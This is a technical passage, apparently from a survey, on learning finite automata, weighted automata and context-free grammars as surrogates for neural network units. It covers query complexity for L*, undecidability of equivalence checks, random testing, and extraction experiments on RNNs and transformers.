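Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton, k the number of tokens in the alphabet, and m the length of the longest counterexample. Prefixes with different rows belong to different classes, so the table never has more than n distinct rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, which limits the learner to n equivalence queries. Every new column separates two previously identical rows, so there are at most n columns.

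The upper part can be longer, because each of up to n − 1 counterexamples may add m prefixes. It has at most n + m(n − 1) rows, and with the lower part the whole table has at most

(k + 1) × n × (n + m(n − 1))

entries. Björklund and colleagues give the total running time as O(km²n² + kmn³). If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, m is at most proportional to n, and the time falls to O(kn⁴).

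The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a variant that extracts one useful continuation from each counterexample instead of storing all its prefixes. It still needs at most n equivalence queries, but the number of membership queries is at most

n²(k + 1) + n log₂ m.

To process a counterexample of m tokens, the learner replaces its first i tokens with the prefix that represents the state the proposed automaton reaches after reading them. When i = 0, the text is unchanged, so the unit's response is too. When i = m, the response must differ, because the automaton is wrong about the counterexample. The response must therefore change between two consecutive values of i, and a binary search finds such a pair in about log₂ m queries.

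In the worked example, the one-state automaton is in state ε after every token. Replacing the first token of qq with ε leaves q, and the unit is silent on q, so the response changes at i = 1. The learner therefore adds the prefix q and the continuation q. The table is then not closed, because the row of qq is (1, 1) and neither upper row matches it. The learner moves qq to the upper part and now has all three states.

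In this variant, a counterexample of a thousand tokens adds only about ten queries. The total number of queries depends more on the number of states and the size of the alphabet, which for a language model is its whole vocabulary.

### Membership queries without equivalence queries

According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone can never identify the target regular language, just as no finite set of labels can. If the learner knows an upper limit on the number of states, only finitely many languages remain, and enough membership queries will identify the right one, though the number needed can be enormous.

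Suppose a unit fires only on one secret text of three tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257³, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, three-token texts. A teacher that has not chosen the secret in advance can answer "no" to every query while at least two candidates remain. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate, so the learner may need to try all but one. At a million texts per second, that would take about four years.

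Angluin (1988) notes in *Queries and Concept Learning* that an automaton for a single string of length ℓ needs only ℓ + 2 states, or five in this case. There are k^ℓ candidates, so their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only membership queries can learn all regular languages in polynomial time, even when given the number of states.

A three-token trigger is somewhat easier to find if it works whatever text comes before it, because one text can then test many candidates. A text of 1,024 tokens contains 1,022 runs of three tokens, and the model gives the unit's value after each. Testing every candidate would still take at least 1.2 × 10¹¹ texts.

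A better way around this difficulty is to use a real unit's activation, which is a number, whereas a membership query returns only yes or no. If the activation rises a little whenever one more token of the trigger is correct, a learner can find the three tokens one at a time in at most 3 × 50,257 = 150,771 runs. But the activation may not rise this way, and a unit that stays at zero until the whole trigger is present is as hard to learn as the theorem implies.

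L* can learn a unit that fires only on the secret text because the teacher does the whole search. L* first proposes that the unit never fires, and the teacher must answer with the only counterexample, which is the secret. Angluin also showed that if equivalence queries returned only yes or no, without a counterexample, a learner using membership and equivalence queries would still need exponentially many queries.

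The learner must also be able to propose that the unit never fires. Pattern languages can be identified in the limit from positive examples, but they don't allow this proposal because no pattern describes the empty set. The patterns without variables include every possible secret. Angluin proved that learning the patterns of length ℓ exactly can take 2^ℓ − 1 queries, even with both membership and full equivalence queries. A narrow hypothesis class can therefore make positive examples sufficient for identification in the limit and still make exact learning very slow.

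### Equivalence queries without membership queries

A learner that uses only equivalence queries can identify any regular language by enumeration, given enough time. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that no algorithm using only these queries can do so in polynomial time for all regular languages. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about computation.

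The proof constructs languages that are hard to tell apart using counterexamples. Their strings consist of n blocks of zeros and ones, and each block has two halves of n bits. Each language is defined by choosing one position for each block, and it contains the strings whose two halves match at the chosen position in every block. With n choices in each of n blocks, there are nⁿ languages, and each has an automaton with 3n² + 2 states.

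The teacher uses two kinds of string as counterexamples:

- In the first kind, the two halves of every block are identical. All nⁿ languages contain these strings.
- In the second kind, the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. Such a string belongs to at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the languages, because fewer than three quarters of the positions in each block agree.

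An automaton of polynomial size has too few states to store the first half of a block exactly. Angluin showed that if n is large enough, any such automaton either rejects a string of the first kind or accepts one of the second. The teacher returns that string as a counterexample. A string of the first kind eliminates none of the nⁿ languages, and one of the second kind eliminates at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of them. With n = 100, this fraction is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so a polynomial number of queries leaves almost all the languages consistent with the teacher's answers.

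The difficulty depends on which sets the learner may propose. Angluin's 1988 paper describes a learner that may propose any set, and always proposes the set of strings that most of the remaining candidates contain. Every counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates. For the 100¹⁰⁰ languages with n = 100, this learner needs at most 664 queries. But the majority set may have no small automaton, so this learner does not guarantee the compact surrogate that an interpretability researcher wants.

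*Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* (Ibarra and Jiang, 1988) showed that regular languages can be learned in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone if the teacher always returns the counterexample that comes first in lexicographical order. Always returning a shortest counterexample does not help with regular languages, but it makes the pattern languages learnable in polynomial time.

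### Membership queries on a real unit

For a unit in a language model, a membership query takes one forward pass. The empty string has no last token at which to measure an activation. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) handle this by putting a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text, which gives the model an output for the start state.

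The researcher must fix a threshold before the first query and keep it, since L* assumes that all the answers describe one language. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that the result of a sum in standard floating-point arithmetic can depend on the order of its terms. Even with a fixed threshold, a text whose activation is very close to it might therefore fall on different sides in two runs that add numbers in different orders. A single wrong answer can make L* create a state that the unit does not have.

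A researcher can keep more information about the activation by learning a Moore machine, a finite automaton that gives each state a label from a fixed list instead of only accepting or rejecting. Adriaensen and Maene use a version of L* that does this. For unit A, the invented unit with an activation of 10 on "don't stop" and 3 on any other "stop", the labels could be "strong", "weak" and "off". The machine needs four states, because "off" needs one state for texts that end in "don't" and another for all other texts with no activation. The researcher still has to choose the boundaries between the labels.

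### Vocabulary size

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the lower part of the table has about 50,000 rows for every state. The bound is 9 × 50,258, or about 450,000, membership queries for a three-state unit and about 500 million for a 100-state unit. The query texts can be short, so learning one simple unit this way is feasible. But the queries are tailored to one unit, while a single pass over a corpus gives data on every unit. If each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had three states and no answers could be shared between neurons, the bound would be about 1.4 × 10¹¹ queries.

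A researcher can run many of these queries in parallel, but later queries depend on earlier answers. According to Balcazar (1996), even with polynomially many processors, the time to learn an automaton with n states grows at least as fast as n / log n.

Grouping tokens reduces the number of queries much more. The worked example needed only 11 because x stood for every token except q. In a real run, the researcher would pick one token, such as "dog", to represent the other 50,255. This is safe only if the unit responds to them all in the same way. If a full stop resets the unit's count of q's, L* will not detect the reset, because none of its queries contain a full stop. The teacher would have to return a counterexample that contains one, and the learner would then have to split the group.

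Some extensions of L* learn the groups as they go, by attaching a set of tokens to each transition. They can be efficient only if the sets can be learned efficiently. For a unit that responds to words about music, the learner would have to infer the category's boundary from individual words, which may be the hardest part of the task.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lets the researcher supply this knowledge in the form of rewrite rules. Each rule means that replacing one piece of text with another never changes whether a string is in the language. In the worked example, the rule "delete x" reduces the 11 strings to five: ε, q, qq, qqq and qqqq. A rule that replaces "cat" with "dog" puts those two tokens in one group. If earlier text has no effect on the unit's response to "Hello Tom", the researcher can express that with rules that delete any token before the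 phrase.

The rules also replace some equivalence queries. If a proposed automaton violates a rule, the algorithm finds two strings that should get the same answer but get different answers from the automaton. One membership query then shows which string is the counterexample. A false rule can prevent the learner from ever reaching the target. For example, the last rule above would be false if "Hello Tom" were replaced with the trigger of the GPT-2 feature that an earlier "twitter" suppresses.

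### Units with too many states

The guarantee for L* requires the firing set to be regular. If it is not, no finite automaton matches it exactly, and the learner keeps adding states as long as it receives counterexamples.

Bergsträßer and colleagues give some reason to expect that the texts that activate a unit form a regular set. They study a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads from a single position, and show that every such transformer has an equivalent finite automaton. The transformer accepts a text if the dot product of a fixed vector and the last token's final vector is positive. This test closely resembles checking whether an SAE feature exceeds a threshold.

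The automaton can be far too large to learn. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = 6. For some languages, the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states may take far too long even for a small network. The languages in the proof are artificial, and most units may need far fewer states.

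L* also has to match the unit on strings that no one would write, such as the same word four times in a row. Training on ordinary text does little to shape how a unit responds to such strings, and irregular responses can add states to the learned automaton that are irrelevant to normal use. Adriaensen and Maene found a related effect in whole transformers. Models trained only on valid sequences did not learn the state that an automaton enters after an invalid one.

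Their main experiment shows that L* can work well on a small scale. They trained one-layer transformers to track the state of simple automata over the alphabet {0, 1}, with three training runs for each of seven languages. They then used L* to extract a Moore machine from each transformer, approximating the equivalence query with the model's activations. For five of the languages, the extracted machine exactly matched the one the transformer had been trained to imitate in all three runs, and each extraction took about 0.3 seconds or less. For a sixth language, the machines matched in two of the three runs.

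Extraction can recover the intended machine without describing the transformer exactly. For one of the five languages, which models movement along a row of three squares, the extracted machines were all correct, but they matched the transformers' predictions only 95% of the time on the last ten positions of 100-token sequences. The transformers made mistakes on long sequences, and the approximate equivalence check missed these mistakes when it accepted the machines.

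## Checking a surrogate when no teacher can confirm it

L* needs a teacher to confirm that its proposed automaton is exactly right, and no such teacher exists for a unit in a real network. The available substitutes all give weaker guarantees, and researchers have mostly tried them on whole networks rather than single units.

### Computing the answer from the weights

A researcher can read all of a network's weights, so a program might be able to work out from them whether the network matches an automaton. How hard this is depends on how precisely the network stores numbers and how long the texts can be.

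Many of the results concern recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The network's only memory is a vector called the hidden state, which it updates using each new token. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered recurrent language models that have ReLU neurons and compute with exact fractions of any length. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such model and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give every string the same weight.

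A network of this kind can simulate any computer program. The proof depends on one neuron that stays at 0 while the program runs and goes to 1 if it halts. The alphabet has one token, a. As long as the halting neuron is at 0, the network ends the string with probability 1/2 at each step, so the string aⁿ gets probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A one-state automaton gives the same probabilities. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

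The same construction applies to single neurons. If an algorithm could always determine whether a given neuron in such a network ever fires, it could also determine whether any program halts. No algorithm can do that, so even the surrogate "this neuron never fires" cannot be confirmed in general.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks are equivalent. Deterministic weighted automata are far easier to compare, and the time this takes grows with the alphabet size and the cube of the total number of states.

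These proofs need numbers of unlimited length, because the network stores the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is equivalent to an automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. So an algorithm can decide equivalence in principle, but 50 values of 32 bits give about 10⁴⁸¹ states.

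| Question | Precision | Text length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a ReLU recurrent network equal a probabilistic automaton? | Exact fractions | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The same | Exact fractions | At most m tokens | EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than c on some string? | Fixed, even 2 bits | At most m tokens | NP-hard |
| Are two hard-attention transformers equivalent? | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

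Marzouk and de la Higuera proved the results for recurrent networks, and Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the one for transformers. No algorithm solves every case of an EXP-hard problem in polynomial time. Here m is written in binary, so each extra digit doubles the range of lengths to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Under standard assumptions, an EXPSPACE-complete problem takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

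If both models define valid probability distributions, an algorithm can determine whether they differ by more than c on a string of any length. It compares them on one string after another until the remaining strings have a total probability below c under each model, since the models can't differ by c on any of those. A unit's activations don't add up to a fixed total, so this method does not work for them.

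Deciding whether a hard-attention transformer, in which each head reads from a single position, accepts any text is just as hard. A small transformer of this kind can count to enormous numbers, so its shortest accepted text can be doubly exponentially long. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that verification is undecidable for some transformers with more realistic attention if their precision is unlimited.

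A finite context window rules out texts of that length but still allows far too many for a program to try them all. These results all describe worst cases. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such large counters and are therefore easier to verify.

### Random tests

Angluin proposed in 1988 to replace each equivalence query with a random test. For the i-th check, the learner draws

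(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

texts, rounded up, and compares the surrogate with the unit on each. If they disagree on a text, that text is a counterexample and the learner continues. If they agree on all of them, the learner stops and returns the surrogate.

Here ε is the error rate the researcher will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance that the procedure returns a surrogate with a higher error rate. If a surrogate is wrong on at least a share ε of texts, the chance that every draw in check i misses the error is at most (1 − ε) to the power of the number of draws, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. Over all checks, these chances sum to at most δ. The term i ln 2 therefore offsets the learner's repeated chances to pass.

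With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check takes 369 texts, the second 439 and the tenth 993. L* makes at most 100 checks for a 100-state unit, which would take about 380,000 texts in total, far fewer than the bound of about 500 million membership queries for the same unit. The draws have to be independent, so a researcher should take only one prefix from each document.

A surrogate from this procedure is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with a probability of at least 95%, it is wrong on fewer than 1% of texts from the same distribution as the test texts. It could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of text.

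Suppose a unit fires on one text in a thousand. A surrogate that predicts it never fires is wrong on only 0.1% of texts, so it meets the standard, and it passes the first check 69% of the time. Most SAE features that Paulo and colleagues examined fire less often still, so ε has to be well below the unit's firing rate for the guarantee to be useful. With ε = 0.0001, the first check takes 36,889 texts, which still takes little compute. But that check would miss a trigger that occurs in one text in ten million 99.6% of the time.

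A language containing a single secret string of n bits can take exponentially many queries to identify exactly, but Angluin showed that the number of random samples needed to identify it approximately grows only linearly with n. If the sample doesn't contain the secret string, the learner names any string it has not seen. That answer is probably wrong, but it counts as approximately correct because neither the named string nor the real secret is likely to be drawn from the distribution.

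Random tests don't require access to the network's internals. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use them to replace an earlier method's check, which relied on the hidden states of recurrent networks, so their method also works for transformers and any other system that returns only "accept" or "reject". They also note that the earlier method tested the network only on well-formed strings, so it gave no information about how the network treated other strings. They sample more widely to estimate how far the network departs from the kind of grammar they extract.

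Random tests can work well when a small automaton exists. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) used random walks to look for counterexamples while L* learned controllers from a benchmark. Training a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network, took orders of magnitude more data than L*. But the controllers were finite automata, and a researcher cannot assume that a unit is one.

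### Comparing the surrogate with hidden states

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) search for counterexamples more deliberately in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They build a second automaton from the network's hidden states and compare it with the candidate that L* produces.

1. The method divides the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one. Each region becomes a state of the second automaton, and the first hidden state found in a region determines its transitions.
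2. It explores both automata together, starting with the shortest strings, and records which L* state corresponds to each region.
3. If the network and the L* automaton disagree on a string, the method returns that string as a counterexample.
4. If one region corresponds to two different L* states, some continuation separates those states, because L* always proposes a minimal automaton. The method adds this continuation to the strings that led to the region and runs the results through the network. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, the method has found a counterexample. If not, the hidden states in the region behave differently, so it splits the region.

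For example, suppose a network accepts every string with at least two q's, and L* has already proposed the correct three-state automaton. If the strings x and q lead to the same region, that region corresponds to both "no q yet" and "one q". When q is added to the end of each string, the network rejects xq and accepts qq, as the automaton predicts, so the region was too coarse. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that leaves the widest margin between two groups, then splits the region in two.

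Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified the string. For the same reason, every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats strings. But the method can accept an automaton that is too simple. If there is only one region and L* proposes an automaton that rejects every string, the search tests only the empty string, x and q before it stops, so it never finds qq.

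As precautions, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split along ten dimensions, which creates up to 1,024 regions. They note that, even then, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

They tested the method on networks trained to recognise four kinds of language:

| Target language | Alphabet size | Result |
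|---|---|---|
| Seven standard test languages, up to 5 states | 2 | All recovered, each in under 2 seconds |
| Nine random automata with 10 states | 3 | Eight extracted automata with 10 or 11 states, one with 155 |
| Balanced brackets mixed with letters | 28 | Correct up to nesting depth 8 |
| Simple email addresses | 38 | No usable automaton in 400 seconds |

The automata for the random languages matched their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average, even on strings of 1,000 tokens. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden dimension in half, often produced over 60,000 states on the same networks. In a larger set of 54 runs, the new method recovered the exact target language 36 times. In one run, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

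The bracket networks show the weakness of random tests. No finite automaton can recognize the whole language, but each counterexample let L* add one more level of nesting to its automaton. When Weiss and colleagues used random strings to find counterexamples instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other in the same time, because random strings almost never contain deep nesting. The search through hidden states also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

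The email network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Before running out of time, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings. The network had apparently learned something far more complicated than its task. The search exposed mistakes that the test set had missed, but it did not produce a readable surrogate.

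### Extraction from transformers

Adriaensen and Maene adapted this method to transformers, using the activation vector just before the output layer as the hidden state. In a recurrent network, the hidden state determines how the network responds to all later input. But a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so two texts can produce the same vector at their last token and still lead to different outputs later. Adriaensen and Maene reply that a transformer that has learned a regular language must in effect compute the automaton's state after every string.

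Their transformers learned from 32-token strings. Extraction started from all three-token strings and had a 30-second limit. Recovering the intended machine was most misleading for parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. Extraction returned the correct parity machine in two of the three runs, even though the transformers were right at only 46% of the last ten positions on 100-token strings.

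Over the three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers at 50% of those positions, which is no better than chance. This is probably because the search compared them only on short strings, where the transformers do compute parity.

Extraction was more useful for some of the transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained only on valid strings. Those trained on strings containing only ones were wrong at every tested position of the long strings, but the extracted machines predicted the transformers' answers perfectly. The researchers could then see which language the transformers had learned instead. But for brackets nested up to two levels deep, all three extractions ran out of time, and the last machines produced matched the transformers' answers at only 62% of positions.

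### From a whole network to one unit

All of these experiments extract a network's final decision or output label. To study a unit, a researcher would instead read its activation and apply a threshold. This takes less computation because the model can stop at the unit's layer. Other parts of the method are harder to apply to units.

The experimenters trained their networks on languages they had chosen, so they usually knew that a small automaton would be a reasonable description. We don't know this for a unit in a large language model, because nobody chose its language. Even when the intended language is simple, the automaton can be too large to extract, as it was for the email network.

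The method also needs a hidden state for the unit, and the unit's activation alone doesn't contain enough information. For example, a unit that fires from the second q onward has an activation of zero after both x and q, but adding another q makes it fire only in the second case. The vector that the unit reads contains more information, but later activations also depend on what attention can retrieve from earlier tokens. The full memory consists of the stored attention data for every earlier token, in the unit's layer and all layers below it. This memory grows with the text, so a fixed set of regions in one vector space is not guaranteed to capture it.

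The search tries every token from every region, so the number of strings it needs also grows with the size of the vocabulary. The languages in these experiments had alphabets of 2 to 38 symbols. With 1,024 regions and GPT-2's vocabulary, one search would need about 51 million strings.

### Solver-checked explanations

A constraint solver is a program that either proves that no input meets a set of conditions or returns one that does. If the conditions describe a surrogate, a network and a disagreement between them, the solver can answer an equivalence query for a limited set of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies this idea to circuits, which are small parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task.

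The solver can handle some components of a transformer much more easily than others:

- Linear maps, comparisons and activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, are easy to encode.
- Sparsemax, an alternative to the usual attention weighting, also consists of straight pieces.
- Attention scores multiply two unknown vectors together, and the output multiplies the resulting weights by more unknown values. Somani found that these products make the formulas intractable at the size of GPT-2.
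- Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, involves division and square roots.

Somani therefore changed the model, starting from a GPT-2-sized transformer with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU. Somani removed the normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose positions based on the tokens there. The final circuit decides whether a text needs a single or double closing quotation mark. The verifier proved in 67 seconds that the circuit follows the reference rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

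The proof covers the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, and the solver had already found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to check its answers. The proof also shows that changing the circuit's final vector by up to 0.01 in each coordinate never changes an answer.

Somani built this circuit after failing to find small, exact circuits in the trained model. One circuit for choosing a closing bracket was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. With 512 prompts used for selection, the result was 255 of 256. The bracket circuit was correct on all 512 prompts in another new set only after it had grown to include all 144 attention heads.

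Somani instead leaves the original circuit unchanged and trains a small ReLU network to imitate it. He then searches a family of templates, which can include counters, switches and tests for particular tokens, for a program that fits the examples, and uses the solver to check whether the program and the ReLU network ever disagree. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver confirmed that they agree on every input in the bounded set. For a circuit that tracks quotation marks, the program fitted every example used to find it, but the solver found a disagreement on a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the ReLU network both output a single one.

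A counterexample refutes only one program. The whole template family is refuted only if a search shows that no other program in it fits the data, and Somani says the search was complete within its family. A program outside the family, with another counter or a different kind of memory, could still be right. When the solver confirms a program, the result applies to the imitation, and it carries over to the circuit only if someone has checked the imitation against the circuit on every input in the set.

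The last step in computing an SAE feature is easy to encode because it is a linear map followed by ReLU. The Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues describe have an activation function that is not piecewise linear. Both kinds of unit also depend on attention and normalisation in the layers below, which remain the main obstacles.

### Weighted automata for activation values

A surrogate that predicts only whether a unit fires discards the strength of its activation. A weighted automaton gives each string a number. It has a starting vector λ, a matrix M for each token and a final vector μ, and its value for a string w₁…wₙ is

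f(w) = λᵀ M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) μ

For example, a weighted automaton with two states can count the q's in a text. It keeps the vector (1, c), where c is the count so far. The matrix for q changes this vector to (1, c + 1), the matrices for all other tokens leave it unchanged, and μ returns the second entry. A Moore machine cannot do this for texts of unlimited length because it has only finitely many output labels.

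Researchers can find the number of states needed from the Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix p, a column for each continuation s, and the value f(ps) in each cell. A weighted automaton with d states can compute f exactly if the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. For the q counter, each cell is the count in p plus the count in s, so the rank is two.

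An average is harder for a weighted automaton to compute. Suppose a unit's activation is the share of tokens so far that are q, which a single attention head can compute by weighting all tokens equally. Take prefixes of i tokens with one q and continuations of j tokens with none. The matrix entry for each pair is 1/(i + j), and the rows of such a matrix are all linearly independent. The rank is therefore infinite, so no weighted automaton computes this average exactly for texts of every length. The list-depth signal that Gao and colleagues found is an average of this kind.

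Weighted automata are a closer match for some recurrent networks. Svete and Cotterell (2023) proved in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* that simple recurrent language models are equivalent to a subclass of weighted automata in which the weights are probabilities. They also showed that the number of neurons needed to represent an arbitrary deterministic automaton of this kind grows at least in proportion to its number of states times its alphabet size. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe several methods for extracting weighted automata from recurrent networks, including one that uses regression to answer equivalence queries but has no theoretical guarantee.

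In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to a transformer with one attention layer. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent computation that processes earlier tokens one at a time, keeping the logarithm of their total attention weight and a running weighted average of their values. (Their last step mistakenly divides by the total weight again, though the running average already includes that division.) The attention weights depend on the last token of the text, so the recurrent network must either be given that token in advance or keep a separate average for every possible last token.

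They then choose a maximum length θ, fill in a Hankel matrix for all prefixes p and continuations s up to that length, and approximate it with a matrix of rank r. A second set of matrices, with entries f(pσs) for each token σ, gives the automaton's transitions. If the Hankel matrix has rank r, the automaton is exact for texts of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, its error on each of these texts is at most the matrix's approximation error times a factor that depends on θ, r and the vocabulary size.

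The construction turns the attention output into a single number, which could be the activation of a unit in the first layer. But the simplified transformer leaves out much of a real layer, and the Hankel matrix has about V²ᶿ entries for a vocabulary of V tokens. The matrix has 3,969 entries with two symbols and θ = 5, but about 6 × 10¹⁸ with GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues say this growth has kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

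## Units that track nesting and context-free languages

When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on brackets, each counterexample added one more level of nesting. The process had no natural end, because no finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting. To handle every depth, a surrogate needs a stack or a grammar. Algorithms exist for learning such surrogates, but they require stronger assumptions than L* does.

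### How an automaton grows with depth

Suppose a unit fires whenever at least one bracket is open, and a closing bracket with nothing to close has no effect. An automaton with states 0, 1, …, D can reproduce this unit's output on every text nested at most D deep. Its state is the number of open brackets, and an opening bracket in state D leaves it in state D. An automaton with fewer states would fail because, for some i < j ≤ D, it would be in the same state after i opening brackets as after j. If i closing brackets follow in both texts, the unit does not fire at the end of the first but fires at the end of the second, while the automaton gives the same output for both.

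The shortest text on which the automaton fails has D + 1 opening brackets followed by D closing ones. One bracket is still open, but the automaton is back in state 0.

With several bracket types, the automaton grows much faster. A unit might fire when every bracket so far has been closed by one of its own type. For round and square brackets, its automaton needs a state for every possible sequence of up to D open brackets, plus one for texts that already contain an error, which makes 2ᴰ⁺¹ states. That is 64 for D = 5 and over two million for D = 20. A network can store the same information compactly. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that a two-layer state-space model can handle K bracket types to depth h with a memory that grows only as h log K. A network may therefore track the pattern easily even when the automaton is too large to read.

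*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) explains that matching one type of bracket requires only a counter, while matching two types requires a stack. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that none of the recurrent networks it tested learned the language with two bracket types. It also cites a theorem that every context-free language can be obtained from a bracket language by keeping only the strings that belong to some regular language and then rewriting the symbols.

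A researcher cannot tell a depth-limited unit from an unlimited one using only shallow examples, just as short lists could not distinguish L₃₀ from L∞. If the deepest activating text has depth D, the automaton with states 0 to D accepts all the examples, and its firing set is smaller than the unlimited unit's. The researcher can run the model on the text of 2D + 1 brackets described above, but each such text tests only one depth limit.

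### Substitutable languages

Under some assumptions, a learner can infer unlimited nesting from very shallow examples. In *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, Clark and Eyraud (2007) define a context of a string u as a pair (l, r) such that lur belongs to the language. A language is substitutable if any two strings that share one context share all their contexts. This condition resembles 0-reversibility, but it involves the text on both sides of a string.

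The language {aⁿcbⁿ}, which contains c, acb, aacbb and so on, is substitutable. If two strings u and v share a context, then either both contain c or neither does, because every string in the language has exactly one c.

- If neither contains c, both are runs of a's or both are runs of b's, and the context fixes the length of the run. So u and v are the same string.
- If both contain c, each has the form aⁱcbʲ. The context fixes the difference i − j, and that difference determines every other context.

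The condition fails without the central marker. In {aⁿbⁿ}, the strings a and aab share the context (a, bb), since aabb and aaabbb are both in the language. But only a can appear in the context (a, abbb), because aaabbb is in the language and aaababbb is not.

Now read a as an opening bracket, b as a closing one and c as some token x. The language becomes x, (x), ((x)) and so on, and it could be the firing set of a unit that responds when the brackets around x have all been closed. Given only the examples "x" and "(x)", Clark and Eyraud's learner works as follows:

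1. It lists every run of tokens inside the examples. These are "x", "(x)", "(", ")", "(x" and "x)".
2. It puts two runs in the same group if they share a context in the examples. Only "x" and "(x)" do, because each is a complete example. Call their group S.
3. It makes each group a placeholder and adds a rule for every way of cutting a run in two. Cutting "(x)" after "(x" gives a rule that builds S from the group of "(x" and a closing bracket. Cutting "(x" gives a rule that builds that group from an opening bracket and S.

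Together these rules amount to S → ( S ) and S → x, which generate the language to any depth, although the deeper example had only one pair of brackets. The learner can generalize to any depth because the class excludes every depth-limited version. If the limit is D, then "x" and "(x)" are both in the language, but after wrapping each in D pairs of brackets, only the string made from "x" is still in it. If the real unit stops at depth five, the learner will still infer unlimited depth, and no activating example will contradict it.

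Clark and Eyraud prove that, for a substitutable target, the learner never accepts a string outside the language and is correct once it has seen a certain set of examples, at most one for each rule of a grammar for the target. It runs in time polynomial in the total length of the examples. The examples can be very long, since n rules can describe a single string of 2ⁿ tokens. The learner's grammars also grow quickly, with up to one placeholder for each distinct run of tokens in the data.

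In a small test on made-up sentences, the learner's grammar generated the question "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" although the learner had seen no question of that form. It did not generate the incorrect version, which moves the "is" of "who is hungry" to the front.

The class is too narrow to include the unit that fires while any bracket is open. That unit fires on "(", "((" and "(()", and the learner puts all three in one group, S, because each is a complete example. Splitting "(()" into "((" and ")" then gives the rule S → S ). Since "(" is also in S, the grammar accepts "()", even though the unit does not fire on it. More activating examples cannot correct this error.

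### Supplying trees or answering queries

A learner can do more if it sees how each string divides into phrases. Sakakibara's *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Structural Data in Polynomial Time* represents this structure with derivation trees that omit the names of the placeholders. The learner asks whether a given tree is valid for the target grammar, and it proposes grammars and receives trees as counterexamples. It finds a grammar that gives the right strings with the right structure, in time polynomial in the size of the largest counterexample and the number of states in the smallest tree automaton for the target's trees. A tree automaton works from the leaves up, assigning each node a state based on its label and its children's states.

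For units that respond to program code, a parser could supply the trees, but these would show how the programming language groups the tokens, which may differ from how the unit groups them. Running the model on a text returns only an activation, not a tree.

Clark extended L* in 2010 to a class of context-free languages that includes all the regular ones, using ordinary membership and equivalence queries. Each language in the class has a grammar in which any two strings produced by the same placeholder are interchangeable in every context. This requirement is weaker than substitutability, because strings produced by different placeholders may share some contexts and differ in others. The class contains {aⁿbⁿ} and the balanced brackets, so it covers a unit that fires when every bracket has been closed.

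No finite set of placeholders is enough for the open-bracket unit, because it fires on "(", "((", "(((" and so on, and no two of these are interchangeable. A researcher could instead learn the texts on which the unit does not fire, after excluding those with stray closing brackets.

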